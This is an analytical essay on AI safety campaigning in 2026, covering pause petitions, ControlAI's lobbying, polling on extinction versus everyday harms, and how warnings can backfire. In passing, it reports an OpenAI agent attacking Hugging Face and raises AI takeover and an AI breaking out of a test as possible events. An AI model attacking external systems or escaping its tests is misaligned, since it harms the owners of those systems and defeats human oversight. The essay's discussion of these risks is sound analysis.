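Campaigners spent three and a half years asking for a pause without getting one. OpenAI paused its training about two months after its agent attacked Hugging Face. The timing strongly suggests that incidents mattered more than petitions.

**Capabilities.** Burnham said that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. AI companies knew more about this than any campaigner did, and their leaders could have become alarmed by what they saw in their own laboratories.

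A joint limit puts a company that is worried about AI risk at less of a competitive disadvantage than slowing down alone. A company that isn't worried could also support a limit that holds back its competitors.

Strict federal rules looked more likely after the Democrats' victory in the midterms. A company that expects regulation may propose its own rules to influence which measure regulators use. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is easy to game.

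These causes can also make campaigns more effective. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) found that more than 125 legislators already supported ControlAI when the Hugging Face attack became public in July. They could propose a bill within weeks because the group had one ready. This is how a campaign would matter under John Kingdon's theory of policy windows. The theory would also explain why years of campaigning seemed to achieve little until something went wrong.

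World leaders also became more vocal that September. Several called at the United Nations for a slower race to superintelligence, and some heads of state jointly called for control of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute wanted more. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the speeches but asked for practical solutions, and Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wanted immediate limits on using AI to improve AI.

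Governments had still not turned most of these statements into rules by early December. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a British government that could not agree on how strict its rules should be or which risks they should cover. Burnham later indicated that international principles should come before a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government made more progress on funding. Burnham's office said the Budget had allocated another £500 million to testing advanced AI, to cyber-defences that use AI, and to protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how much was for testing, the part closest to AI safety research.

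The campaigns of 2023 may have had a delayed effect. If they helped turn the British taskforce towards safety, they also deserve some credit for the institute's warnings to Burnham three years later.

### Extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners disagree about which dangers to talk about. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that campaigners should start with harms closer to people's lives, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships. They offer three psychological reasons.

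- People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and may dismiss a message that reminds them of it.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI seems unrealistic.
- People pay more attention to things they can relate to their own experience, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because it relies on terror management theory, which predicts that people reminded of death will defend their existing beliefs. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) tried to reproduce one of the theory's best-known experiments with about 2,200 people in 21 laboratories and found little or no effect. Other researchers dispute the analysis, but a campaign should not rely heavily on the theory.

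The survey evidence is better. In June 2025 Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. When asked about particular effects, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI.

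But about 60% of people in various polls also worry about losing control of AI, according to the same paper. Judged by concern alone, extinction would do about as well as jobs. The argument for everyday harms depends more on the paper's message test, in which messages about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst. Messages about mental health, another everyday harm, also did badly, but would have been about average without one about an AI therapist.

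Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, following news reports about teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The rise is some evidence that concrete tragedies make people more interested in regulation. The low number of searches for "AI extinction" is weaker evidence against talking about extinction, since a worried person might search for something else or not search at all.

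The events of September 2026 complicate their case further. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned in a post that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post passed 150 million views. A message about extinction can evidently spread widely, but this one may have spread because of who wrote it, and a campaign group could not have produced the same effect by copying his words. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that earlier researchers had quit with similar warnings, but that this time senior staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed.

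The most important question is whether worry about everyday harms leads people to support action against catastrophic ones. Trippenbach and colleagues expect it to create demand for "structural measures", but they did not test this. Someone who fears for their job may want retraining, and a parent may want age limits on chatbots. Neither policy would fund research on controlling more powerful systems. Warnings about extinction make a more direct case for that research, but they persuade fewer people to act and could just as easily lead to demands for a ban.

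Campaigners don't have to choose only one approach. The Seismic Foundation signed the Pro-Human declaration alongside ControlAI, which talks mainly about extinction.

### The public, officials or the laboratories

Judging by ControlAI's own figures, talking to politicians seems to win their support more quickly than asking the public to write to them. British subscribers to its mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which won an estimated five to ten supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. In meetings, about half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed. However, the emails cost the group little and may have made some politicians more willing to meet its staff.

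Evidence from other campaigns is less favourable to private briefings. Friends of the Earth persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and had a climate bill in the government's programme 18 months after its campaign began. Greenpeace collected nearly 224,000 pledges from voters in 2023 but got only modest direct contact with politicians. Public pressure seems to work best when campaigners connect it to a particular law, though Friends of the Earth also had far more staff than ControlAI.

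Ministers decide more than ordinary MPs do, but campaigners have much less access to them. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry had almost nine meetings for every one with anyone else. This ratio shows that ministers hear far more from companies than from others, but not that companies control policy, since many of the meetings were surely about routine business.

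The third approach is to persuade the people who build AI. They can change a company's plans without waiting for a law, and the safety researchers who work there have the expertise to argue with managers. But this approach has limits. The heads of the three leading companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, then spent three years building more powerful systems. They may have sincerely agreed with the statement and still feared losing to each other. Agreement inside the companies therefore seems unlikely to change much without an outside rule or a deal between rivals.

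### How warnings can backfire

Investors and governments that hear AI could be dangerously powerful also learn that it could be powerful, and there is historical evidence that warnings have had this effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, had been warning about superintelligence since the early 2000s. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind to find funding and had played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but Musk also helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared that Google would control AI. He paid for safety research the same year.

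Governments may react in the same way. Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean both official recognition of the threat from superintelligence and "serious and significant investment" in British AI. The two aims can be compatible, since a country with its own AI industry may have more say over international rules. But a government could pursue the investment without recognising the threat.

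None of this shows how much investment the warnings caused. By 2026 AI companies had large revenues, so investors had little need of Yudkowsky's warnings to see that the technology was valuable. The effect was probably larger when few people took advanced AI seriously, so the early warnings could have sped up AI more than later ones do.

Warnings could also divide people by party. A senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's claims as a "doom loop", and President Trump attacked the wider campaign later that month. So far, politicians seem more divided than voters. ControlAI's supporters come from all the main British parties, and in American surveys from the summer of 2026, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted more regulation. But those surveys came before Trump's attack, so they can't show whether his supporters have since changed their minds.

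Campaigners also risk losing credibility. The pause letter's organisers did not check early signatures, and the list briefly included Xi Jinping, China's president. The mistake distracted from the letter for a few days, but tens of thousands of people still signed. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do about the danger. A bill to ban superintelligence had reached Parliament two days before this criticism appeared in Fortune, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described a similar effort in the United States, so proposals existed even if Coxon did not offer one.

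Warnings with dates carry a larger risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. If the true figure is 10%, there is a 90% chance that humanity will survive the decade, and many people will then conclude that he was wrong even though his estimate was right. Campaigners can reduce this problem by also predicting smaller, earlier events, such as an AI system breaking out of a test. People can check these predictions while there is still time to act on the larger warning, and campaigners who get them wrong should lose credibility.
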